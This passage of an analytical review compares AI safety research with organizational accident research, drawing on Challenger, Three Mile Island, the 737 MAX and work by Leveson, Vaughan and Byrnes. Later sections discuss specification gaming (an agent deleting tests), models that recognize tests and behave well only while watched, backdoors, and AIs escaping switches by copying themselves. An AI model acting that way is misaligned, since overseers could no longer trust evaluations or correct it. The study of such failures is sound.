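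AI safety and AI ethics researchers attend many of the same conferences but mostly write papers separately. Some of Bo and colleagues' interviewees appreciated a conference that brought the communities together, but felt that the contact it offered was superficial. A shared task might work better for accident research, but this is largely untested. An investigation of a runaway AI agent is a plausible place to start, since it needs expertise in both organizational safety and machine learning safety.

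### Whether the separation needs a special explanation

The separation between these two fields may not be unusual. There are thousands of research specialties, and nobody can follow more than a few. Supervisors, colleagues and reviewers influence reference lists in all of them, so the influence described above explains why specialties in general stay apart, but not why these two are further apart than most, if they are.

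AI safety researchers also overlook work in fields much closer to their own. Transformer reports that specialists in natural language processing are frustrated because newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods. Both groups study language models, so if the newcomers miss this work, it isn't surprising that they also miss organizational research on aircraft carriers.

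Ordinary specialization best explains why most technical papers don't cite the other field. It is a weaker explanation for a paper about how AI companies should report incidents or who should be allowed to stop a test, because accident research covers the same subject. Anyone writing such a paper has a practical reason to look for that research, as hospital researchers did after 1999.

Some AI safety papers do cite organizational safety research. *Epistemic Norms* cites Turner, Perrow, Vaughan and Leveson, and the 2023 survey of catastrophic risks cites six works from the field. But these two papers stand out partly because of those references, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. A fairer test would compare the references in every paper on incident reporting from the first ten years of AI safety's interest in the subject with those in the equivalent medical papers. If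 the medical papers cited accident research much more often, ordinary specialization would not be enough to explain the difference.

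## Disagreement over what has to be made safe

The two fields often mean different things by "safe", so a machine learning student who started one of Leveson's books might soon give up on it. Accident researchers mostly treat safety as a property of a whole system in use, including its people and rules, whereas much technical AI safety work treats it as a property of a model. For example, AI researchers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, measure how often it refuses, and conclude that it has become safer, but Leveson would probably say they had measured its reliability rather than its safety.

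### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson uses Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999, as one example of how meeting a specification differs from avoiding accidents. When the probe extended its legs during the descent, they gave off brief spurious signals. The software treated these as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the probe was still in the air. The legs and the software were both reliable, but the designers had overlooked how one would affect the other.

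A human operator can be unreliable but safe. Someone who ignores the written procedure is unreliable by definition, yet may prevent an accident if the procedure doesn't suit the circumstances. Leveson thinks the accident at Three Mile Island happened partly because the operators followed the instructions from their training.

Safety equipment can contribute to an accident even when it works as designed. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) analyses a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. While operators were restarting a reactor, an automatic device closed an outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, the tower that burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. The operators and designers had believed that the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst.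 Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. An AI company that relied on last year's safety tests for an updated model would make a similar mistake.

The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose a hospital uses one to summarize patients' records, and it always lists drugs in the order doctors first prescribed them. The hospital's ordering software treats the last drug on the list as the current one. Both programs meet their specifications, and no test of the summaries alone would find a fault, but a patient who has gone back to an earlier drug gets the wrong one.

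### Dobbe's version for AI

In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. He criticized *Concrete Problems* and similar research for concentrating on a system's mathematics, such as its objective, data and parameters, and paying too little attention to how people use it.

One of his cases is software that predicts where crime will occur. Engineers might remove every measurable bias from its predictions, but officers who already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will still make more arrests there. If the police then use those arrests to retrain the model, the bias returns. An engineer who treated the police force as part of the system, along with the model, would have foreseen this.

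Another case is the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in 2016, when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the highway. Tesla's first statement emphasized that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged mistakes by both drivers, but found that Autopilot's design let a driver stop paying attention for long periods and that the car could not have recognized the truck. Dobbe suggests that Tesla could make the vision system detect crossing trucks or restrict Autopilot to places where such errors can't be dangerous. The first repair changes the model rather than how people use it, so a systems view doesn't rule out technical work.

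He also says that anyone controlling a hazardous process needs four things: a goal that includes safety, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. In his account, the Dutch authorities lacked most of these when, with the help of a risk classification system, they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. They based decisions on illegitimate data, had no safeguards, and did not know what an accusation would do to families, some of whom had to sell their homes.

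All of these systems had one main use and an identifiable operator. The developer of a general-purpose model may have millions of customers and cannot inspect how each of them works, but whatever it builds into the model is present wherever the model is used. That is a good reason to work on models. Dobbe's method allows for this work, because engineers set safety goals for the whole system and then translate them into requirements for each part. In the runaway test, for example, only the model could meet the requirement "stop if the server seems to belong to a stranger." The disagreement is over whether anyone can call a model safe before knowing how people will use it.

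### The *International AI Safety Report*

In February 2025, Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) made the same criticism of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Governments had asked for the report at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and 96 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Dobbe objected to its glossary, which defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs and gave dangerous information, misuse and costly malfunctions as examples. The glossary defined a system as one or more models plus components such as filters and a user interface, but did not include users, operators or working rules.

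Bengio's team concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Dobbe answers that this is a finding about reliability, which is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. He argues that facial recognition can be accurate and still be dangerous in the hands of people who want to persecute a minority. He also points out that AI weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong without endangering anyone, because airlines can correct them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

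The weather example is the better of the two because Leveson defines an accident as an unplanned loss, and a persecutor's use of facial recognition is planned. A hazard analysis would include that use as a problem only if the victims helped decide which losses to prevent.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because a claim of safety needs a context and a general-purpose system has no particular one. He would rather use something simpler for many safety-critical jobs. He makes the 2025 report sound narrower than it was. It recommended risk management across the whole organization, including separating the staff who own a risk from those who oversee them and those who audit both. It also listed safety cases and overlapping layers of defence. Dobbe acknowledges that the report called for system safety, but complains that the executive summary left this out.

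Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) partly address his criticism in the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where parts of the chapter on risk management cover institutional challenges and society's resilience. They also warn that models now often distinguish a test from real use, which makes it harder to establish a model's safety by testing it before release. Dobbe was an informal reviewer, and one of the four core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had worked with him on *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to AI.

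On the other hand, Bengio and colleagues divide their section on malfunctions into "reliability challenges" and "loss of control". They also narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. They make no policy recommendations, so they could hardly have adopted Dobbe's advice to keep general-purpose AI out of safety-critical work.

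By 2026 the systems view had official support but little practical effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing AI systems together with the setting in which people use them, and notes that audits of organizational safety are uncommon. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) observed that none of the leading AI companies described in detail a structured way of finding hazards. Safety engineers had also made their case to AI researchers in person at a UK AI Safety Institute conference in November 2024, where Bloomfield and Rushby discussed what AI companies' safety frameworks could take from the engineering of systems such as aircraft flight control (*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024).

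### Which harms count

People who work on AI also disagree about what it should be safe from. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has undergone concept creep, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam coined in 2016 for the gradual broadening of what words about harm mean. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. It now also covers adults at work, people online, and acts that happen only once.

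Fearnley and Habli start from a definition common in industry, that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards for electronic safety systems and for cars rest on a similar idea. Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" has since come to cover other kinds of harm, particularly systemic injustice and human extinction, and also milder harm, such as damage to mental wellbeing. They attribute much of the change to the technology, since a chatbot, unlike a valve, can adapt to a user's emotional weaknesses. They see costs and benefits in the change but don't judge whether it is progress overall.

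Their account works better for injustice and wellbeing than for extinction. Extinction is harm to human health on the largest possible scale, so it is new only in being so speculative and distant. The history is also doubtful. "Creep" implies that AI researchers inherited the engineers' concept and stretched it, but the philosophers and mathematicians who founded AI safety began with extinction and only later turned to small accidents, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase or putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The engineers did not all share the narrow definition either. Leveson counts the loss of a mission, money or information as an accident if the loss is serious enough.

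Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety researchers define their field too narrowly in practice, often speaking as if it were only about catastrophes caused by future systems and increasingly describing it as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, partly because a field's boundary influences what its members are expected to read.

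They worry that describing the field as safety engineering keeps social harms out, whereas Dobbe thinks safety engineering would make AI researchers look beyond the model to society. Kroll and colleagues, who favour Leveson's methods, leave open whether the language of safety engineering would oversimplify the richer view of social harm that activists and researchers want.

Whether safety is a property of the model or of the whole system is a separate question from which harms count. A researcher who scores a model's answers for racial bias has a broad view of harm but treats safety as a property of the model. Someone who studies how tired staff might let a dangerous model escape has a traditional view of harm but treats safety as a property of the system. Persuading AI researchers to adopt Leveson's view of systems would therefore not settle which harms they should work on.

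Accident research has no obvious place even under the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini divide the field into non-empirical work, which includes proposals for governance, and empirical work on understanding AI systems or preventing harm from them. Fieldwork inside an AI company is empirical, but it studies people, so it fits none of these groups comfortably.

### The case against borrowing

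The best argument that AI safety researchers have little to borrow comes from one of them, Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). He was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. Byrnes doesn't claim to be an expert on reliability, but he spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and an instrument package for the Parker Solar Probe.

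He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do whatever a very able person can, including starting and running a company. He imagines an AGI assigned to do what Jeff Bezos did with Amazon, and compares it with the devices his colleagues built.

| What engineers need | A measuring instrument | An AI that builds a company |
|---|---|---|
| A full specification | One reading every few milliseconds, within set limits of error | Nobody can list what it should do |
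| A known environment | Stated ranges of heat, vibration and radiation | A world that may be very different from today's |
| Deep understanding of the device | Calculations predict its performance from its parts | No such calculations exist |
| Realistic tests | Engineers compare detailed measurements with predictions | No safe test resembles AIs acting freely around the world |

In 1994 nobody could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because none existed. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do what nobody had thought of, so Byrnes doesn't expect better documentation to solve the problem. A longer list of instructions also wouldn't help with the last two rows.

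Although Byrnes begins his post by rejecting Achiam's advice, he also concludes that somebody has to find an AI equivalent of the demanding practices engineers developed for systems that must work the first time. The Parker Solar Probe's instruments had to work the first time they entered the sun's atmosphere. Byrnes argues that people will have no second chance either once AIs can spread around the world and entrench their power. He calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum". The equivalent for AI would perhaps involve specifying and testing its motives instead of its actions, but he doesn't know how to do this. He also thinks that AI companies lack the ability, culture and time to do it, and mostly don't want to.

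Some accident researchers had already raised a similar difficulty. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote La Porte and Consolini's remark that people in high reliability organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The space shuttle's engineers did not know that much about the shuttle. Foam had been coming off its fuel tank for two decades without anyone fully understanding why, and at any time NASA was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, on a vehicle with just over 4,000 critical components. Dulac and colleagues doubted that lessons from aircraft carriers would help much with technology so poorly understood, and large neural networks are understood even less well.

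### Replies to Byrnes

One reply is that engineers need to specify only what must not happen. Leveson separates a system's mission from the constraints on how it may pursue that mission. A chemical plant's mission, for example, is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison its neighbours. A commenter on Byrnes's post made the same point using Leveson's methods. If lightning must never strike a device, its designers can treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent, without describing everything else the device does. They also do not have to foresee every cause. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship could sink.

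Byrnes anticipated part of this. He says nobody knows how to guarantee that an AGI will obey even a simple prohibition such as "don't break the law". A longer list of rules would not solve the problem, he argues, because an AGI that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes in any list, and one that follows their spirit would need only "don't do bad things".

That is a reply to people who want to build the prohibitions into the AI, but not to those who would build them into its surroundings. In the runaway test the hazard was a route to the internet, and an engineer could have closed that route without knowing anything about the agent's motives. Troynikov, another commenter, proposes limiting an AI's computing power and electricity, and being able to cut power to its data centre with a switch, which engineers know how to make reliable.

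This approach works while the controls are stronger than the agent and somebody knows when to use them. Dobbe's four conditions show where it would fail. A controller has to observe and understand the process, and people can do neither very well when an AI makes thousands of decisions an hour using methods they don't understand. A switch is also little use once the AI has copied itself elsewhere. An AI meant to build a company needs money, customers and an internet connection, so limits strict enough to be dependable would remove much of its value.

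Byrnes and Dobbe both doubt that anyone can fully specify what a general-purpose AI should do. Dobbe concludes that people should not use such an AI where lives depend on it. Byrnes, however, expects companies to build one anyway because it would be worth so much, so he wants a way to make it safe.

A second reply is that many organizational lessons concern the developer, whatever it builds. Staff at an AI company can report near misses, and managers can let a junior engineer stop a test, even if the model has no specification. This reply is compatible with Byrnes's argument. His description of good engineering includes committed staff and organizations that analyse faults and near misses, and he never says that those practices can't transfer.

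The objection about technical knowledge limits this reply but doesn't refute it. A sailor can stop flights because he can see that something is wrong on the deck, whereas an engineer reading an AI's transcript may not recognize the danger. But Vaughan studied engineers who had to judge damage to the shuttle's seals without fully understanding it, and people deciding whether to release a model are in a similar position. Her work may therefore transfer better than the carrier studies, even though the carriers had the better safety record.

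According to a third reply, people will have to manage very many AI agents rather than one, and engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Another commenter suggests that if 99.9% of the agents are well behaved, redundancy, fault tolerance and something like law enforcement could handle the rest.

How much redundancy helps depends on whether the agents fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that three agents vote on whether an action is safe, and each is wrong once in 1,000 times. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. But if one error in ten comes from a flaw that all three share, the majority will be wrong about 100 times in a million. Copies of one model share all their training, so a trick that fools one will often fool the others, much as cold weather disabled both of Challenger's seals. Models from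 different companies would fail more independently, though they learn from much of the same text.

The 99.9% figure also comes from testing. Byrnes points out, in reply to a different commenter, that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless at high speed in cold rain. Leveson's definition of reliability likewise applies only under given conditions. Engineers can build a safe system from unreliable parts when they know roughly how the parts fail, but a change of conditions could alter every agent's behaviour at once. Building a system this way therefore helps with occasional mistakes but not with the unfamiliar situations that worry Byrnes most.

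The first two replies justify applying accident research to today's AI companies and the tests they run. None of the three replies provides the deep understanding of an AI's motives that Byrnes thinks people will eventually need, so they don't refute his second conclusion.

His argument also can't explain why AI safety researchers so rarely cite Perrow or Vaughan. He published it only in 2026, and it concerns engineering practice and says almost nothing about the sociology of accidents. Yet he also claims that AI companies lack the culture for rigorous engineering, which is a claim about organizations, and the only support he cites for it is a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky. Accident researchers could test that claim by interviewing and observing the companies' employees.

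## Ideas that arrived late or not at all

Accident researchers have named the ways careful people come to accept a danger and the reasons a warning may never reach anyone able to act on it. AI safety researchers have applied few of these ideas, mostly in the last few years. They have learned a good deal about machines that pass a test without being safe, but accident researchers seem to have used even less of that work.

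### From a damaged seal to the launch of Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets were stacks of steel cases, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, the second as a backup for the first. In 1977 engineers pumped water into a case at high pressure and found that the joint opened, although the designers had calculated that it would close. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, doubted that this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center warned in memos in 1978 and 1979 that it could cause a catastrophe. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Thiokol apparently never received the memos, and nobody has found a reply.

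The shuttle first flew in April 1981, and after its second flight that November, inspectors found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring, which nobody had expected it to touch. They never found worse damage on a primary ring in that type of joint, yet nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. As more rings came back damaged, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In the summer of 1982, after new tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring stopped working once the pressure in the motor had risen far enough. That December they reclassified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but the flights continued.

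In 1985 inspectors found erosion on a backup ring, which meant the primary ring in front of it had failed. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it six times in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the two levels of management above Marshall knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch time would be about 26°F (−3°C). They had no data for anything so cold, and that evening they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay. Thiokol reversed its recommendation while its engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at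 Marshall, decided not to take the matter to the next level of management, although his deputy thought he should. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

### How a danger becomes normal

Diane Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance comes from the history of the space shuttle's O-rings. At first, any contact between hot gas and a ring counted as a fault. Thiokol then plausibly attributed the contact to holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and managers came to believe that a damaged ring would still seal with plenty of margin. Every safe return seemed to confirm this. The worst damage in this type of joint had come on the second flight, so later damage there fell within a range that a shuttle had already survived.

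Even the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had partly accepted the O-ring damage. One of them, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol, testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly in conditions for which the company had data.

Safe flights are evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seem to the people counting them. The space shuttle flew 24 missions safely before Challenger was lost on the twenty-fifth. If every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance of completing the first 24 safely. Those flights also provided little evidence about the risk of launching in freezing weather.

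Barkett and colleagues contrast Vaughan's account with what sociologists call the amoral calculator, a manager who knows an action is dangerous and decides the profit is worth the risk. On Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch sincerely thought it was safe. If she is right, replacing them would have done little good, because their successors would have inherited the same data and the same habit of interpreting it. Her account also explains how the burden of proof shifted. Early in the program, engineers had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe.

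Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, is that division of labour and hierarchy can keep warnings from decision-makers, even when nobody tries to hide them. NASA's readiness reviews started with the contractors and rose through three levels of NASA management, each certifying the work below it. The paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick but contained nothing about the O-ring problem. A team from Thiokol and Marshall spent part of 1985 testing the rings, but it didn't report to the shuttle program manager.

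The commission judged it highly unlikely that the senior managers would have launched if they had known all the facts. But its evidence also points to causes other than structure. It found that NASA had minimized the joint problem in briefings, and Reinartz confirmed that he had decided to keep the engineers' warning at his own level. Structural secrecy explains why one manager's decision was enough to stop the warning, but not why he made it.

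### Drift and everyday work

Safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses "drift into failure" for a slower and wider process, in which an organization under competitive pressure moves towards the edge of safe operation in steps that each look reasonable. The software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 developed in this way. Boeing first designed it as a minor system to push the aircraft's nose down in rare, steep climbs. Over time the company gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and an assessment found each change acceptable. Unlike normalization, drift does not require people to notice a departure, such as a burnt ring, and learn to excuse it.

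Resilience engineers also distinguish work as planned from work as done. At Three Mile Island, the operators were used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting them, since nobody could treat every one as a crisis. By 1979 the written procedures no longer described how they ran the plant. Managers who know only the procedures will misjudge what their organization can cope with, though resilience engineers don't regard such a gap as a fault in itself.

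An AI company could easily develop a gap of this kind. Suppose its policy requires a full set of tests for dangerous abilities on the final version of every model. The tests take ten days and the release schedule allows four, so the staff test a slightly earlier version and repeat a sample of the tests on the final one. This may be sensible, but people who read the policy will misunderstand what the company does, and its executives may too.

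### Four mechanisms in AI laboratories

Barkett and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, thirty years after Vaughan's book. As far as they know, it is the first sustained attempt to apply research on normalization of deviance to the most advanced AI companies. They look for four mechanisms in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX cases and then in AI laboratories. Some AI safety researchers already knew of normalization of deviance, since the 2023 survey of catastrophic risks had cited Vaughan.

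| Mechanism | In a past disaster | In AI laboratories, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping schedule left doubters to prove that a flight was unsafe | Companies and countries race, so people who urge caution carry the burden of proof |
| False assurance from past success | Each shuttle that returned made the next approval easier | A model passes its benchmarks, its release goes quietly, and the company trusts both the model and the tests |
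| Structural secrecy | Information about the Three Mile Island reactor never reached people who could have used it | Safety staff, product staff and executives work separately, and safety researchers resign |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Companies define, conduct and enforce their own safety evaluations |

The evidence is better for some of these ideas than for others. Outsiders can check who writes a company's safety policy, because the policies are public. The evidence for structural secrecy is mostly the public resignations of safety researchers, which may instead be evidence against it. Jan Leike, one of those researchers, was an OpenAI executive when he left in 2024. If an executive resigns because the company puts products first, its leaders have probably heard the warning and rejected it. That might be worse than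 structural secrecy, but it is a different problem, and better reporting channels would do little to fix it.

Normalization of deviance also requires a norm. NASA had a written design standard for its joints, so anyone could see that a burnt ring departed from it. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies have no mature standard, and argue that practices which would otherwise count as deviant become the standard. That may be true, but without a written standard, deviance is harder to identify than it was in the shuttle case. It would be easier to test the narrower claim that companies increasingly depart from their own written policies after earlier departures have done no harm.

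### What disasters can't show

Barkett and colleagues concede a further limitation of the three cases. They chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators produce such detailed records after a disaster. The cases can therefore show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 hazardous projects show all four mechanisms, and that five of those 500 end in disaster while none of the other 500 do. A researcher who studies only disasters will find the mechanisms every time, yet 99% of the projects with all four mechanisms end without disaster. The mechanisms could still be a cause, since disasters occur only where all four are present, but finding them in a new organization would be a poor basis for predicting disaster there.

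Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered: oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as a sign that normalization comes with managing risk under competitive pressure. But commercial aviation has an excellent safety record. If normalization occurs there too, finding it in an AI laboratory doesn't show whether the laboratory is more like NASA in 1986 or an ordinary airline.

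They acknowledge that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, they suggest that researchers code every revision of the companies' safety policies as stricter or looser and compare the dates with other events. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, and looser rules after a rival's release would suggest normalization. The proposal is good because anyone can carry it out, though new findings and rival releases may arrive in the same month. It would also measure only work as planned, so if a company left its policy untouched for years while its staff found quicker ways to comply with it, the study would record no change.

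The obvious alternative is to watch people work, as the Berkeley researchers did on aircraft carriers. Outsiders have rarely been able to do this at the leading AI companies, and Barkett and colleagues had only public sources.

### Six lessons and a charge

Kroll and colleagues cover more disasters in less detail. They describe six lessons they think the AI field hasn't learned. Organizations perceive risk poorly, reward the wrong things, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. Their example of poor risk perception is a program that chose patients for extra medical care, using the past cost of their treatment as a measure of need. Black patients in the United States had received less expensive care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had worried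 about bias but didn't see it in the measure they chose.

The lessons are plausible, but we can't tell from the cases how much each one matters. Chernobyl illustrates three of the six, and the account doesn't establish whether less haste or better records would have saved the plant. Kroll and colleagues take from Perrow the idea that correctly working parts can interact disastrously, but Chernobyl is an awkward example because Perrow himself denied that it was a system accident. They admit that any study of risk reduction is limited, because a system that has had no trouble may still be dangerous.

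Some evidence comes from inside technology companies, where earlier researchers interviewed people who work on fairness and ethics in AI. Those employees reported that incentives and organizational structure got in their way. It is unknown whether the staff who test the most powerful models would say the same.

Kroll and colleagues also offer an example of technology companies learning. Site reliability engineers at large internet companies give each service an "error budget", an amount of failure that managers agree to in advance. A service that must work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used those minutes, the engineers can insist on delaying new features, and an executive who overrules them has to accept a formal review. The practice directly addresses haste and bad news. Kroll and colleagues think it works because leaders commit beforehand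 and because a company wants to avoid downtime anyway. A company may not have the same incentive to avoid harming other people.

They argue that much concern about AI safety rests on the mistaken assumption that AI is so novel that safety must be "reinvented from scratch", and they cite Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others as examples.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that methods for making software safe should not be expected to generalize to machine learning, because nobody writes a trained model's rules and nobody can repair it with a short patch. But it warns only against relying *exclusively* on older engineering practice. It also urges researchers not to put off "safety engineering", and cites Leveson's book, a report on aircraft system safety and work on high reliability organizations. Its argument about novelty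 resembles Leveson's own, since she developed a new accident model partly because the old ones coped badly with software. Five years earlier, two of its four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had co-written *Concrete Problems*, which cited no accident research.

Hendrycks then moved further from the position that Kroll and colleagues attribute to him, and by 2026 the charge no longer applied to him. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) adopted Leveson's view that safety is an emergent property of people and technology together. They criticized the search for a single root cause and told AI researchers to consider safety culture, the resources of safety teams and pressure to produce. In the textbook chapter *Safety Engineering*, Hendrycks (2024) placed AI safety within the broader field of safety engineering and recommended both Leveson and Perrow.

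He wasn't the only reader. The LessWrong post *Engineering a Safer World* recommends Leveson's book of the same name. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication for alignment researchers, called the book a good overview of safety engineering but too detailed for that audience. Kroll and colleagues would have a stronger case if they accused AI safety researchers of reading accident research without using it. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended considering safety culture four years before Barkett and colleagues tried to apply Vaughan's work to AI companies at length.

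### Machines that follow the letter

AI safety researchers have also developed ideas that accident researchers could use. One is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests, much as the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* switches off its vision.

Accident researchers know a lot about people who satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. Kroll and colleagues describe companies that produce mountains of useless documents to comply with a rule, and offices that adopt the minimum procedure the law demands. They don't discuss models that game their objectives. Human behavior is only a partial guide to what models do, because a clerk who games a rule usually knows what the rule is for and has limited time to look for loopholes. Training can try an enormous number of strategies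 and reinforce whichever ones score best, even if no person would have thought of them.

David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, came closer in a December 2025 talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. He warned that the industry is "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice" (Woods, 2025). He used Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded automation to explain the danger in the machines themselves. Wiener is also a forerunner of AI safety research, but Woods's slides cite none of that field's work on the problem.

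His version of the idea is also different. The literal-minded machine in the talk can't check whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it does what would be right in a different situation. The 737 MAX software did this when a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the plane's nose. An agent that deletes the tests may have an accurate model of its situation, but its objective is wrong, and better sensors wouldn't fix that.

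The most direct attempt to describe gaming in the language of safety engineering comes from an AI researcher. Hendrycks's chapter, *Safety Engineering*, treats it as a hazard and applies an equation that disaster planners use:

Risk = probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability

The chapter's risk equation has four factors. For a slippery floor, they are the chance that someone who steps on it will fall, the hardness of the floor (severity), the number of people who cross it (exposure) and the fragility of their bones (vulnerability). For an AI that might game its objective, monitoring reduces exposure, limiting the AI's power reduces severity, and a more accurate objective reduces vulnerability. The chapter presents the equation as a guide to thinking rather than rigorous mathematics, and it shows that improving the objective is only one of several options. But the equation works best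 when changing one factor doesn't affect the others, as when a warning sign keeps people off a slippery floor. By contrast, a developer who trains a model against a monitor may teach it to game the monitor as well.

Interpretability has also received little attention. Kroll and colleagues mention it in passing, among methods that leave operators and users to spot the risks. That description fits software that explains a recommendation to a doctor, and Woods reports that such explanations didn't improve the joint performance of people and AI. Technical AI safety researchers, however, more often examine a model's internal activity so that its developers can find a problem before release. Barkett and colleagues do connect interpretability with accident research. They compare evaluators who can't see inside a model with the operators at Three Mile Island, who couldn't work out the state of the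 reactor, and they want interpretability funded as a prerequisite for safety.

One talk and two papers are a very small sample. Nobody seems to have systematically searched the safety science journals of 2025 and 2026 for these ideas, and some people who work with Leveson's methods do know them. Rismani, for example, helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which warns about models that can tell a test from real use.

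### A component that may recognize an inspection

That last ability causes the most trouble for existing accident models, because they mostly contain two kinds of component, people and machinery. People make mistakes, and Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume good faith. Machinery breaks or does something its designers didn't foresee, but it does so whether or not anyone is watching. The engineers who pressurized the booster case in 1977 could argue about what the result meant, but they didn't have to consider whether the joint behaved differently because they were observing it.

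A language model may be able to recognize when it is being tested. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the tests resemble real use, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Now suppose the model recognizes 900 of the tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. The company can't make this correction because it doesn't know which tests the model recognized. More thorough testing may not help either. Engineers can learn more about a steel joint by adding instruments, but extra monitoring of a model may make the test easier for it to recognize.

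Leveson's method can accommodate part of this. Analysts using it already consider how the feedback a controller depends on could be missing, late or wrong. They generally look for causes unrelated to how dangerous the process is, such as a broken sensor or a delayed report. A model that behaved badly only outside tests would produce its most reassuring feedback during tests, when that reassurance was least justified. An analyst could add this to the ways feedback can fail, but only after learning that it can happen. Woods warned about the danger of a machine that can't tell which world it is in, so his warning doesn't cover a model that is dangerous because it can tell tests from real use.

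Hendrycks and colleagues described a related problem in 2021. Someone secretly trains a facial recognition system to open a door for anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery, and the system passes every test in which nobody wears it. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring the exhaust on the road. Testing in real use is a sensible precaution for AI too, but a powerful agent that failed such a test could do far more harm than a car that emits extra fumes. Investigators could also find Volkswagen's code and the people responsible for it. If a language model learns to behave differently in tests, there may be no such code to find, which is one reason AI safety researchers want to look inside models.

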